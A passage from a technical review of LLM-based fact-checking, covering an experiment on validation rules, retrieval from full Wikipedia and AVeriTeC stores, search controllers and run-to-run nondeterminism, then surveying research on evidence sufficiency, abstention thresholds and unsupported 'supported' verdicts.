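- **Attribution:** if the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "announced", a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said what, and when.

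A change to NEI is harmful if the original verdict matched the gold label, beneficial if NEI matches it, and neutral if neither does.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Harmful | Beneficial | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

On the Wikipedia claims, the rules raised the total number of correct verdicts by one for FEVER and left it unchanged for FEVER 2.0. On AVeriTeC, they reduced the total from 71 to 65.

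Most of the damage came from the attribution rule, partly because its trigger was crude. One claim was that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by March 11, 2020. The word "declared" triggered the review, which rejected a correct refutation based on a passage saying there were no confirmed cases on that date. Another claim was that 35% of revenue goes to states, and the program mistook the noun "states" for a verb.

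This is a bug in one system, as Pavlíček and colleagues more or less concede, and we can learn little from it about validation in general. Still, from the accuracy score alone, the bug would have looked like an overcautious judge. The team found it only because they had kept the verdicts from before and after the check.

The Labor Day error has a simpler remedy, which is to have a program work out the verdict from the stances that the judge assigned to the passages. Five of the 18 replaced verdicts followed the same pattern, and the program would have got all five right, because the stances pointed to the gold label. Dropping the rules altogether is less attractive, since readers can do little with a verdict that nobody can trace to a passage.

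### When the judge wants more proof than the annotators did

Most of the judge's 15 abstentions look like disagreements about how much inference to allow. This reading is tentative because Claude proposed the categories and no human independently validated them.

One claim calls *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a horror film. The passage describes it as science fiction, the gold label is refuted, and the judge returned NEI. A film can be both, so under the strict convention that makes "Shakira is Canadian" an NEI claim, the judge's abstention is defensible and the label is doubtful. Annotators for *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset based on Wikipedia text and tables, followed a looser rule and marked a claim as refuted if it would mislead them, given the evidence.

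On AVeriTeC, four of the judge's eight abstentions involved claims that, according to the evidence, came from satire or invented news. The annotators accepted this as refutation, but the judge's stated reason for abstaining was that the passages contained nothing about the event itself. The other four required a further step, such as dividing one stated count by another to check a percentage. More searching would not obviously help with any of the eight. Clearer instructions about which inferences to accept might help, though nobody has tested that here.

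### Ten judges read the same packets

To see whether these problems were limited to one small model, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same packets for all 293 claims. The models came from eight families and had 9 to 122 billion parameters.

All ten models ended with NEI on some of the 215 claims whose gold label was supported or refuted. The counts ranged from 17 claims, for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, to 82. The 27- and 122-billion-parameter Qwen models had 37 and 28. Of the 476 such abstentions in total, the judges produced 391 and the validation rules produced 85.

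The effect of the rules varied widely by model. One model gained four correct verdicts and another lost 15, mainly because the second often reported low coverage for verdicts it had marked as supported. The Labor Day contradiction appeared 27 times across eight of the ten models. In 19 of those cases, the passage stances pointed to the gold label.

This comparison is weaker than the main experiment. Nobody checked whether the packets were complete, so some of the abstentions may have been justified, perhaps especially on the 26 claims where at least seven of the ten judges abstained. The team also ran the comparison earlier, with an older prompt and without the attribution rule. It included no frontier model comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, which Usmanova and colleagues tested.

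### The same claims against full collections

Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the single-pass system had to search the full stores.

| Small store → full store | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.0% → 62.0% | 74.2% → 57.0% | 65.0% → 36.0% |
| Complete packets | 65 → 54 of 66 | 62 → 55 of 62 | 99 of 100 answer sets → 6 of 99 page sets |
| Correct on claims with gold evidence | 57 → 56 of 66 | 44 → 45 of 62 | 65 → 36 of 100 |
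| Correct on NEI claims | 24 → 6 of 34 | 25 → 8 of 31 | 6 → 1 of 7 |

In the Wikipedia columns, the number of complete packets fell from 127 to 109, but the system got 101 of the 128 claims with gold evidence right in both stores. Other passages may have settled some of the claims whose recorded evidence was missing. Almost all of the loss was on NEI claims, where correct verdicts dropped from 49 to 14 of 65.

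The small stores had made the NEI claims easier to judge. For 39 of the 65 claims, the store contained nothing on the subject, and the judge got 38 right. For the other 26, it contained sentences recorded for a closely related claim, and the judge got only 11 right. Full Wikipedia has pages on the subject of nearly any claim, so the harder case becomes the normal one. The judge made 51 errors on NEI claims with the full store, and in 48 of them it answered supported or refuted.

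Qiu and colleagues found a similar gap in May 2026 when they trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on scientific claims. A version that learned NEI from examples with a placeholder instead of evidence scored perfectly on other examples of that kind, but recognised none of 54 cases in which the evidence was related to the claim yet insufficient. This result may not apply to Qwen 3.5, since a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without this training did well on the difficult cases. But it shows that a high NEI score can mean very little if the test evidence is off topic.

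Some of the 48 decisive verdicts may also be right. FEVER's NEI label is supposed to cover all of Wikipedia, but by default Thorne and colleagues' annotators saw only the introductions of the claim's main page and of pages linked from it, though they could add other pages they thought of. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that a second look at 618 claims found 87 NEI labels that should have been supported or refuted, and only three errors among the supported and refuted labels. Competing systems had got all 618 claims wrong, so the error rate for the whole dataset is surely lower. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check the 48 verdicts, so it is unknown how many are mistakes.

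The AVeriTeC results are harder to interpret because the small and full stores differ in both their contents and how recovery is measured. The full stores are much larger and contain raw page text instead of answers written by annotators who could see the verdict. A packet from the small stores is complete if it has every annotated answer, while one from the full stores needs only one passage from each page the annotators cited, which may not be the passage that matters.

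For 60 of the 99 claims with cited pages, at least one page was missing from the collection, so no search could have found all the evidence. Missing pages do not explain the whole loss, because correct verdicts also fell from 26 to 13 on the 39 claims with every page present. On the other 60, they fell from 38 to 23. The full set of pages reached the packet for only six of the 39 claims for which the search could have found them all.

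Across all three datasets, the system made 90 errors on claims with gold evidence. In 37 of them, the evidence was not fully in the store, and in 28 it was in the store but not among the candidates. In three, the evidence was among the candidates but was not selected. Two errors were unusable replies, and in the other 20 the system had a complete packet but gave the wrong verdict.

These counts put r at about 0.5, a₁ at about 0.82 and a₀ at about 0.39, though they mix two measures of recovery. On these claims, halving the share of incomplete packets would add about 11 points, while halving the errors on complete packets would add between four and five. Retrieval therefore seems to be the bigger problem here, whereas the judge was by far the bigger problem in the small stores. The 11-point estimate is probably optimistic, because the Wikipedia claims that lost their gold evidence showed no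 net loss of accuracy.

The figure for a₁ also rose from 0.73 to 0.82, though the judge did not change. Nearly all the complete packets in the full stores belong to Wikipedia claims, which this judge handled better than AVeriTeC claims.

### Four search controllers

If the search misses evidence, one remedy is to let the model keep searching. Pavlíček and colleagues tested four search controllers, which are programs that decide what to search for and when to stop.

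The **gate** is the basic iterative search loop, with a limit of three searches.

In the **question ledger**, the model first writes up to three questions about the claim. The program searches for each, and the model marks which ones the packet answers. The program then searches once more for each unanswered question.

The **dependency controller** handles questions that need the answer to an earlier one, such as where Acme's founder was born. It accepts an answer only if the model supplies a quotation that the program can find in the source.

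At each step, the **tool agent** chooses whether to search, read, rerank or finish. It can make up to twelve model calls and six searches per claim before the judge gives the verdict.

| Controller | Model calls per claim, small / full | Accuracy in small stores: FEVER, FEVER 2.0, AVeriTeC | Accuracy in full stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | about 1 / about 1 | 81%, 74%, 65% | 62%, 57%, 36% |
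| Gate | 2.1–2.5 / 2.3–2.7 | 81%, 69%, 65% | 65%, 56%, 34% |
| Question ledger | 4.4–4.6 / 4.6 | 81%, 70%, 64% | 63%, 57%, 37% |
| Dependency controller | 7.9–9.8 / not run | 67%, 52%, 45% | not run |
| Tool agent | 4.3–7.2 / 7.7–10.9 | 80%, 67%, 65% | 66%, 52%, 42% |

There is no reason to expect a gain in the small stores, because the first search had already found nearly everything there. For 273 of the 293 claims, the gate sent the judge the same request as the single pass did.

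The dependency controller did much worse than the rest, largely because its plan, each answer and each quotation had to be in a valid format, and the 9-billion-parameter model often got at least one of them wrong. The team counted the claim as an error when this happened, even though the judge still returned a verdict, so part of the poor result comes from the scoring. A larger model might well manage the format.

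With the full stores, the controllers had room to improve on the single pass. For 19 Wikipedia claims, the store held the complete evidence but the single pass had not retrieved all of it. The gate completed the packet for one of these claims. The ledger completed five packets but made two complete ones incomplete. It changed what the judge read for about four in five claims, but it corrected 18 verdicts and made 16 correct ones wrong.

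The tool agent searched the longest but delivered the least gold evidence. It found complete evidence for 98 Wikipedia claims but kept it in the final packet for only 85, compared with 109 for the single pass. Its six-point lead on AVeriTeC comes more from claims labelled NEI or conflicting, where it got seven right against two, than from claims that had decisive evidence to find.

None of these differences is statistically significant. With about 100 claims per dataset, the team's test can detect only net changes of at least roughly eight to twelve verdicts. The results rule out that a controller recovers much of the lost accuracy, but it could still be a few points more accurate than a single pass.

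### The same request, a different verdict

Small differences in accuracy are also hard to interpret because the judge can give different verdicts on the same request. When the team ran the single pass a second time on the small stores, the judge received 293 requests identical to those in the first run and changed its verdict on 20 of them. On the full stores, 32 verdicts changed, and accuracy moved from 62% to 66% on FEVER, from 57% to 52% on FEVER 2.0 and from 36% to 38% on AVeriTeC. These shifts are as large as most of the controllers' apparent gains and losses.

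Temperature zero is supposed to prevent this. Judging by the server logs, the likely cause was prompt caching, in which a server reuses stored results for the start of a prompt it has already processed. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and reuse can change that order. If two candidate words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply builds on that word.

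*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect in Qwen2.5-7B. With cache reuse switched off, repeated runs produced identical tokens. With it on, the 4-bit version's output differed from its output without reuse in 82.5% of 80 multi-step tasks, compared with 37.4% for the 16-bit version. On 500 arithmetic problems, reuse changed 45% of the 4-bit model's replies, but only 12 answers switched between right and wrong, and the number correct barely changed (453 and 459). Pavlíček and colleagues used the same 4-bit format, so caching is a likely cause in their case too. They did not test this on their own system, and one of their repeat runs remains unexplained.

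Hosted commercial models also vary between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four of them repeat the same comparisons of chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero. The rate at which verdicts flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing answers is a different task from fact-checking, but these results suggest that a single run is weak evidence for a difference of two or three points.

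Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the full-store comparison with the model loaded once, instead of reloaded about a hundred times an hour as in the original runs. Identical requests now almost always produced the same result. The gate corrected seven verdicts and spoiled one, for gains of 1.0 point on FEVER, 4.3 on FEVER 2.0 and 1.0 on AVeriTeC. The confidence interval for FEVER 2.0 excludes zero, but the pooled result does not reach the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07), and the team did not correct for testing several controllers. The ledger (21 corrected, 19 spoiled) and the agent (34 corrected, 24 spoiled) still showed no clear gain. The gate may be slightly useful, but it requires more than twice as many model calls.

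### New claims

The team had used all 293 claims while building the system, and had read its errors on FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC when writing earlier rules for the judge. They switched those rules off for the experiment, but the accuracy figures may still be too high. They therefore ran the single pass and the tool agent on 714 Wikipedia claims they had never used.

The single pass got 55.7% of claims right and the agent 54.2%, with the agent using almost nine model calls per claim. The interval for the difference (agent minus single pass) runs from −5.2 to +2.1 points, which rules out any sizeable benefit from the agent on claims of this kind. The agent's six-point lead on AVeriTeC has not been tested on a second sample.

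The weakness on NEI claims reappeared on FEVER 2.0, where the single pass got 67 of 238 right. Retrieval did much worse than before. Among claims that had complete evidence to find, 58% of the packets contained it, compared with 89% in the original sample, and accuracy was about 60% instead of 73%. The samples contain different claims, so this doesn't prove that missing evidence caused the drop in accuracy. But the original claims may have made the search look better than it is.

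### Is retrieval the main bottleneck?

Usmanova and colleagues call retrieval the primary bottleneck because gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points in their tests. The loss of 17 to 29 points between the small and full stores is similar, and the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

By the identity, perfect retrieval raises accuracy by (1 − r) × (a₁ − a₀). This gain is large when few packets are complete, as was surely the case in the tests by Usmanova and colleagues, where a keyword search found about an eighth of AVeriTeC's gold documents. The gain does not measure 1 − a₁, the share of complete packets that the judge still gets wrong. That share was 27% for the small Qwen model with its validation rules and 13% for Claude Opus 4.8 with gold evidence on AVeriTeC. The judging problem therefore probably shrinks with a stronger model, though the samples and systems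 differ too much for a direct comparison.

Using gold evidence also removes the related but inconclusive passages that a real search returns. On the original Wikipedia claims, those passages seem to account for nearly all of the 17- to 19-point loss. The loss fell on claims labelled NEI (not enough information), and if those labels are right, Wikipedia contains nothing that would settle them. Overall accuracy alone would hide this and suggest that the system needed a better search engine.

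## What does the judge do when a necessary fact is missing?

Suppose the Acme packet holds only two passages: Mira founded Acme, and Mira was born in Alder. A judge can respond to the missing country in three ways. It can abstain and return NEI. It can supply a country from memory, if its training text linked Alder with one. Or it can treat the claim as refuted because nothing in the packet places the founder's birth in France.

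Only abstention is right for this packet. But most benchmarks score the verdict against the claim's recorded label, so any of the three responses can earn a point:

| Response | Verdict | Scored as correct when the claim's label is |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | NEI | NEI |
| Fill the gap from memory | Supported or refuted, depending on what the model recalls | Supported or refuted, if the memory is accurate |
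| Treat silence as refutation | Refuted | Refuted |

A correct label is ungrounded if the judge got it from memory or by treating missing evidence as refutation, because the packet doesn't establish it. A reader can't confirm the label from the cited passages, and the same habits will produce errors on other claims. A judge that remembers a French town called Alder will still return "supported" if Mira came from a Belgian town of the same name. If a judge treats missing evidence as refutation, it will reject every true claim whose evidence the search missed.

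Scoring on AVeriTeC can favour a judge that answers "refuted" whenever its search finds nothing useful. The dataset has far more refuted claims than NEI claims, so if searches fail equally often for every label, this judge will match the label in those cases much more often than one that abstains.

### Deleting a fact on purpose

To detect ungrounded verdicts, researchers need a test in which the correct answer changes when a fact is removed. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) built the first such test for fact-checking in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* and called the task evidence sufficiency prediction. They trained three small language models from 2018 and 2019 (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on the datasets FEVER, HoVer (whose claims need two to four sentences from different Wikipedia articles) and VitaminC (which uses Wikipedia edits that changed a fact).

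A program parsed the gold evidence and deleted one grammatically optional piece, such as a date, a number, an adverb or a subordinate clause. For FEVER and HoVer, it also deleted whole sentences. For example, one claim gives the release date of the film *Colombiana* as 1 October 2001, but the evidence gives 1 October 2011. Without the year, the evidence no longer refutes the claim. The team deleted words instead of replacing them because a new word might itself affect the verdict. They used only claims that all three models had judged correctly with the full evidence.

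Some deletions leave enough evidence to settle the claim, so three crowd workers read each shortened text and decided, without using outside knowledge, whether it was still sufficient. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.81.

The team selected 3,000 shortened texts according to how the models had responded:

| The models' response | Texts | Necessary fact missing, according to the workers |
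|---|---|---|
| All three kept their verdict | 1,000 | 430 |
| They disagreed | 1,000 | 823 |
| All three switched to NEI | 1,000 | 972 |

The models were nearly always right when they all abstained, but much less reliable when they all found the evidence sufficient. Most of their mistakes in the second case involved deleted sentences. Among the texts on which all three models kept their verdict, a necessary fact was missing from 275 of the 400 that had lost a sentence and from 155 of the 600 that had lost a phrase. Failed searches also tend to leave out whole sentences.

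Among the phrases, missing adverbs were the hardest for the models to notice (they detected 21%) and missing dates the easiest (63%). For example, one claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" a screenplay. If the evidence loses the word "heavily", it still establishes a revision, so a model can easily overlook the difference. The ranking is more meaningful than the exact percentages, which depend on how the team balanced the sample.

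Atanasova and colleagues then used deletions as training data. To train BERT, for example, they added a shortened text as an NEI example only if RoBERTa and ALBERT both labeled it NEI. They also added a distracting sentence to some complete evidence and kept the label, so that the model would not learn to abstain whenever it saw irrelevant text. The method needed no new human labels. BERT's macro-F1 on the deletion test rose from 58 to 75 for HoVer and from 60 to 67 for FEVER. On the datasets' ordinary tests, the gains were at most 2.6 points, so a model's score on those tests is weak evidence of whether it notices missing information.

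### Deleting what a language model cites

Four years later, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on larger language models in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. The model reads a set of sentences, gives a verdict and cites the sentences it relied on. A program then deletes those sentences and asks again, four times in all. Every claim is labeled supported or refuted, so as the evidence disappears, a grounded judge should switch to NEI and its accuracy against those labels should fall to zero.

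These are the results on FEVER, with the accuracies after deletion worked out from the published ratios:

| Model | Accuracy with all sentences | After one deletion | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% |
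| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on deletions | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The figures after one deletion overstate the problem, because a page often contains several sentences that settle a claim, and the model may have cited only one of them or the wrong one. That explanation is much weaker after four deletions, when Llama 3.1 8B still matched the label on about a quarter of the claims.

Deng and colleagues attribute the persistence to memory, but their figures combine supported and refuted claims, so some of the "refuted" verdicts that persist may come from treating missing evidence as refutation. The fine-tuned model may also have learned which wordings go with which label in FEVER. It had little training in abstaining, because the team left NEI claims out of the data. The two fine-tuned models have almost the same accuracy before any evidence is deleted, but one of them barely depends on that evidence.

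Training on deletions shows the model each claim twice, once with all the sentences and the gold verdict, and once without the gold evidence and with NEI (not enough information) as the target. On ClimateFEVER, this lowered accuracy with all sentences present to 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning. On SciFact and on Check-COVID, a set of claims about the pandemic, the two methods were within about a point of each other. The test has no NEI claims, so abstaining is always scored as wrong, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the model trained on deletions, which abstains more often.

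These are mostly models from 2024. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested newer ones on claims that come with gold evidence but are labelled NEI. Of the 35 such claims in AVeriTeC's development set, GPT-5.6 Terra gave a decisive verdict on three, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Small 4 on seven each, and gpt-oss-120b on ten. On 50 claims from VitaminC, GPT-5.6 Terra did so 38% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 42%. The samples are too small to rank the models, and Xu had switched off or minimised their reasoning, which may have made them worse. But newer models clearly still have the problem.

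### Sufficient context

Related research uses questions instead of claims. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) aims to separate errors that come from inadequate passages from errors in using adequate ones. Passages are sufficient if they contain everything needed for a definitive answer. A passage that states only that Ali lives in Paris is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it also states that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

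A program can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, so it can be used in a live system. A passage with a false answer can also count as sufficient. Contradictory passages normally count as insufficient, whereas AVeriTeC has a separate label for them.

The team labelled 115 pairs of question and passages by hand, marking whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of the labels, compared with 81% for a program that only checked whether the correct answer appeared in the text. The team then used Gemini to label three larger question sets. In Musique, whose questions take two to four steps, it labelled the passages insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

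The larger models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024) usually answered well when the passages were sufficient. When the passages were insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, though Claude abstained more than the other two. The smaller models, Mistral 3 and Gemma 2, often answered wrongly or abstained even with sufficient passages.

Supplying passages also made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Much of this drop is desirable, since the passages answered some of the questions, but the models also gave wrong answers where they would otherwise have abstained.

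With insufficient passages, the large models were still right 35% to 62% of the time. Joren and colleagues think most of these correct answers came from the models' memory. In other cases the passages supplied one step and the model knew the rest, or the question had only two possible answers and the model guessed. Lucky guesses should be more common in fact-checking, where there are only three or four possible verdicts.

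### One added instruction

Most of these experiments treat a question or claim as a whole. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026) is a pilot study of three-part questions where the reference material covers only some of the parts. The model answers questions rather than giving verdicts, but the study shows directly how often it fills in the parts that the material doesn't cover.

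Mohammadi wrote five scenarios about immigration, education and software, with six versions of the reference material for each. The partial versions were meant to lead the model to a conclusion the material didn't support. In one, a visa applicant asks whether the health surcharge is compulsory, whether healthcare is free once it is paid, and whether the family is covered. The material answers the first and third questions but omits what the payment buys, which could lead the model to conclude that healthcare is free for everyone.

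| | claude-haiku-4-5 | llama3.1:8b |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim on an uncovered part | 71% | 90% |
| The same, with one added instruction | 0% | 6% |
| Covered part left unanswered, with the instruction | 0% | 7% |

The original prompt described the model as an advisory assistant and supplied the material without explaining how to use it. The added instruction was to answer only from the material and to point out anything the material did not cover. Both models could hold back when told to, so the high rates reflect their default behavior. The smaller model also withheld some answers it could have given.

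With the instruction in place, the typical remaining fault was overstating the material. For example, according to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model turned this into a flat "no". The measured rate of this fault varied by grader. Claude-haiku-4-5, which was also the main grader, found an unsupported addition in 2% of its own answers to covered parts, while claude-sonnet-5-5 found one in 17% of the same answers. The drop in gap-filling is better supported because it appeared under both graders, though the study has only 30 cases and a single author.

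Setiawan (2026) had reported a similar result in August, in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. Setiawan took questions from two standard datasets and replaced every passage that contained the answer with a related one that did not. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters were told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, and they answered at most 3% of the questions.

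These rates look much better than Xu's, although Xu's prompt also offered NEI as a verdict. This may be because a missing answer is easier to spot than a missing link. If someone asks for a name and no passage contains a suitable one, the model has nothing to copy. A claim already contains its answer, and the judge only has to accept or reject it. A verdict also covers the whole claim, so the judge can't answer two parts and leave the third open. Nobody has run both tasks on the same models and passages, so this explanation is a guess.

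### Silence as refutation

Some fact-checking prompts forbid the judge to refute a claim just because the evidence doesn't mention something. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) use such a prompt in *LLMpedia*, for which they had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and then checked samples of them. Their judge, gpt-4.1-nano, may return "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with the claim. If the evidence doesn't mention something, the judge must return "insufficient", their term for NEI, for any claim about it.

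In the prompt's worked examples, the claim is that a school was founded in 1920. Evidence that gives 1850 as the founding year refutes the claim, and evidence that gives only the school's location and courses is insufficient.

This rule has a large effect on the results. In a random sample of gpt-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported and 1.2% refuted, and it found the evidence insufficient for 30.5%. A judge that counted missing evidence as refutation would have reported nearly a third of the claims as false.

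As a safeguard, a program checks the judge's explanation of every "refuted" verdict and changes the verdict to "insufficient" if it finds a phrase such as "does not mention". It changed 2.3% of these verdicts, so the judge sometimes broke the rule. The program could also change a correct verdict, because an explanation can correctly identify a contradiction and still note that the evidence does not mention something else.

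A human annotator agreed with 82% of the judge's "refuted" verdicts when the evidence came from Wikipedia and 70% when it came from other web pages, compared with 88% to 94% for the other two verdicts. Saeed and Razniewski explain that people and the judge tend to disagree about whether evidence contradicts a claim or merely fails to mention it. The Wikipedia sample had only 33 refuted verdicts and the web sample only 10, and some of the published counts are inconsistent. An 82% agreement rate means that the annotator labeled 27 of the 33 claims "refuted", but the paper reports only 24 such labels from the annotator in that sample.

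Other researchers have chosen the opposite rule. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) describes a checker for scientific claims that also labels a claim "refute" when a thorough search of the collection finds nothing to support it. That makes some sense for a claim about scientific consensus, since a real consensus should show up in the literature. But it makes the verdict depend on the quality of the search. It also means that two systems following the two different rules can return different verdicts on the same evidence without either making a mistake.

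A fact's absence from the evidence can sometimes settle a claim. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), which tests this kind of reasoning, requires the evidence to be complete for the exact scope of the question. Suppose the claim is that Acme has a shop in Lyon. A complete list of Acme's current shops that doesn't include Lyon refutes it. A partial list does not, nor does a complete list from five years ago. The *LLMpedia* prompt has no exception for complete lists, so a judge that followed it literally would abstain in all three cases.

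### The cost of abstaining

A judge that always returned NEI would never give an unfounded verdict, but it would be useless. Excessive abstention is common. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use retrieved passages, found that many models declined to answer even when they had enough information, and that models differed markedly in this. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of one commercial product's failures were abstentions on questions whose answers it had retrieved. The small Qwen judge that Pavlíček and colleagues tested also abstained on some complete packets.

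Setiawan counts only the questions that a model answers correctly when it has the full evidence, and reports the share on which it abstains when a necessary fact is missing. Including questions the model could never have answered would distort this measure, because the model loses nothing by abstaining on them.

How cautious a judge should be depends on what each error costs. Let q be the probability that the judge's decisive verdict is correct and that the packet establishes it. Let F be the cost of an unfounded verdict and A the cost of abstaining when a sound verdict was available, and suppose that the other outcomes cost nothing. Giving the verdict then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, and abstaining has an expected cost of q × A. The verdict is the cheaper choice when

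q > F / (F + A)

If a publisher considers an unfounded verdict four times as bad as a needless abstention, then F = 4, A = 1, and the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. For 100 claims with q = 0.7, giving a verdict on all of them produces about 30 unfounded verdicts, for a total penalty of 120. Abstaining on all of them loses about 70 sound verdicts, for a penalty of 70, so the system should abstain. If both errors have a penalty of 1, the threshold drops to 0.5 and the totals become 30 and 70, so the system should give the verdicts.

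Xu notes that this is a version of a rule C. K. Chow proposed in 1957 for machines that read characters. The cost A also depends on what happens after an abstention. It is low if the system can search again or pass the claim to a person, and higher if the reader gets no answer.

Nobody knows q, but Joren and colleagues tried to estimate something close to it. Models gave many correct answers even when the passages were insufficient, and abstaining in every such case would have lost those answers. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict whether an answer would be wrong. Its two inputs were the answering model's estimate of its chance of being right and a sufficiency label from a smaller, cheaper rating model. The system answers only when the score passes a threshold, which the operator can move to get more answers or more accurate ones.

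On HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence gave more accurate answers than using confidence alone. Accuracy on the questions answered rose by more than 10 points for Gemma 2 27B when the system answered only those it was surest of, and by over five points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of them. On Musique, where Gemma was right only 18% of the time, the label added nothing. Fine-tuning Mistral 3 on examples with the answer "I don't know" made it abstain more but give fewer correct answers, and it still made up answers more often than it abstained.

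On its own, a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for q. Xu asked a panel of three older models for verdicts on AVeriTeC claims, along with their confidence. Their average confidence was 0.93 when they correctly returned supported or refuted, and 0.90 when they wrongly returned one of those verdicts on a claim whose evidence was conflicting. Any threshold high enough to stop most of those errors would also have blocked many of the correct verdicts.

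## Why do partial passages pass as support?

A search selects passages for relevance, but support is a stricter standard. A passage supports a claim if anyone who accepts the passage should also accept the claim. Partial passages are often highly relevant, so a judge that treats relevance as support will return "supported" when the packet justifies only NEI. This may be one reason the small Qwen judge gave so many decisive verdicts on NEI claims once it could read passages from all of Wikipedia.

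A relevant passage can fall short of a claim in several ways:

| Mismatch | Claim | Passage | What the passage leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | Acme made a profit in 2025. | Acme made a profit in 2023. | The result for 2025 |
| Narrower scope | Acme guarantees all its tools for ten years. | Acme guarantees its spades for ten years. | The other tools |
| Half of a compound claim | Mira founded Acme and still runs it. | Mira founded Acme. | Who runs Acme now |
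| Unconfirmed rumour | Acme is moving to Belgium. | A blog mentions a rumour that Acme is moving to Belgium. | Whether the rumour is true |
| Omitted context | A politician cut the national debt by 15%. | Official figures show a 15% cut. | A 20% rise earlier in the same term |

The debt example comes from *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Unlike in the other four examples, the passage supports the claim as worded, but the missing fact reverses the impression the claim gives.

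### The warrant gap

A verdict can match the benchmark's label even when the text it cites does not support the whole claim. Dey and Collomosse (2026) name this problem in *The Warrant Gap*. They take the term "warrant" from argumentation theory, where evidence must justify a claim and not merely accompany it. In their paper, a warrant is the text that a system cites for a verdict of "supported". It is admissible if it appears word for word in the evidence and entails the whole claim.

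To measure the gap, Dey and Collomosse use a small model trained to decide whether one text entails another. The Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP) is the share of "supported" verdicts whose warrant passes this test. If a system returns "supported" 50 times, cites usable text for 45 of those verdicts, and passes the test on 30, its WSP is 30/50, or 60%. They always report accuracy as well, because a system could raise its WSP by returning "supported" only for the easiest claims.

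One way to inspect a warrant is to break the claim into who, what, when, where, why and how (5W1H). For each question the claim addresses, the model copies any supporting or contradicting text from each document. The basic method returns "supported" if every part has support and no contradiction outweighs that support.

Every part of a claim can have support even when the claim as a whole has none. Suppose the claim is that Mira opened Acme's Lyon shop in 2024. One document states that Mira opened Acme's Paris shop in 2024, and another states that Acme has a shop in Lyon. Together, they mention every person, event, date and place in the claim, but they don't show who opened the Lyon shop or when.

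Dey and Collomosse try to fix this by re-scoring the evidence against the full claim:

1. Pick out the 5W1H questions that the claim addresses.
2. Copy the supporting and contradicting text for each one.
3. Combine these results into a provisional verdict.
4. Reread the evidence and look for text that supports or contradicts the claim as a whole.
5. If the text supports the whole claim, change a provisional verdict of "not supported" to "supported". If it contradicts the claim, change "supported" to "refuted". Otherwise, keep the provisional verdict.

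The last rule misses some errors. In the Lyon example, no text supports the whole claim, but none contradicts it, so the mistaken "supported" verdict stands.

Dey and Collomosse therefore add a final rule that uses the entailment model to score every three-sentence stretch of the documents against the full claim. The rule withdraws a fragile "supported" verdict, such as one pieced together from several documents, if the best entailment score is below 0.4 or the contradiction score is above 0.85. The verdict stands, however, if the warrant or any stretch of text scores at least 0.9 for entailment. The rule can also change some verdicts to "supported" when entailment is high and contradiction is low.

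They tested three small models from 2024 and 2025 on four datasets. FEVER (1,000 claims) and SciFact came with one gold sentence per claim, while 5PILS and DP came with several retrieved documents. The baselines were the basic 5W1H method and direct prompting, in which the model gives a verdict and cites text in one step. Accuracy here only distinguishes "supported" from everything else. Each cell gives accuracy and then WSP, in per cent, before the final rule:

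| Model and method | FEVER | SciFact | 5PILS | DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct | 88 / 69 | 70 / 48 | 72 / 50 | 58 / 46 |
| Qwen3-4B, basic 5W1H | 65 / 56 | 71 / 44 | 71 / 54 | 42 / 30 |
| Qwen3-4B, re-scored | 85 / 73 | 76 / 48 | 74 / 56 | 52 / 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 82 / 48 | 68 / 30 | 76 / 35 | 67 / 30 |
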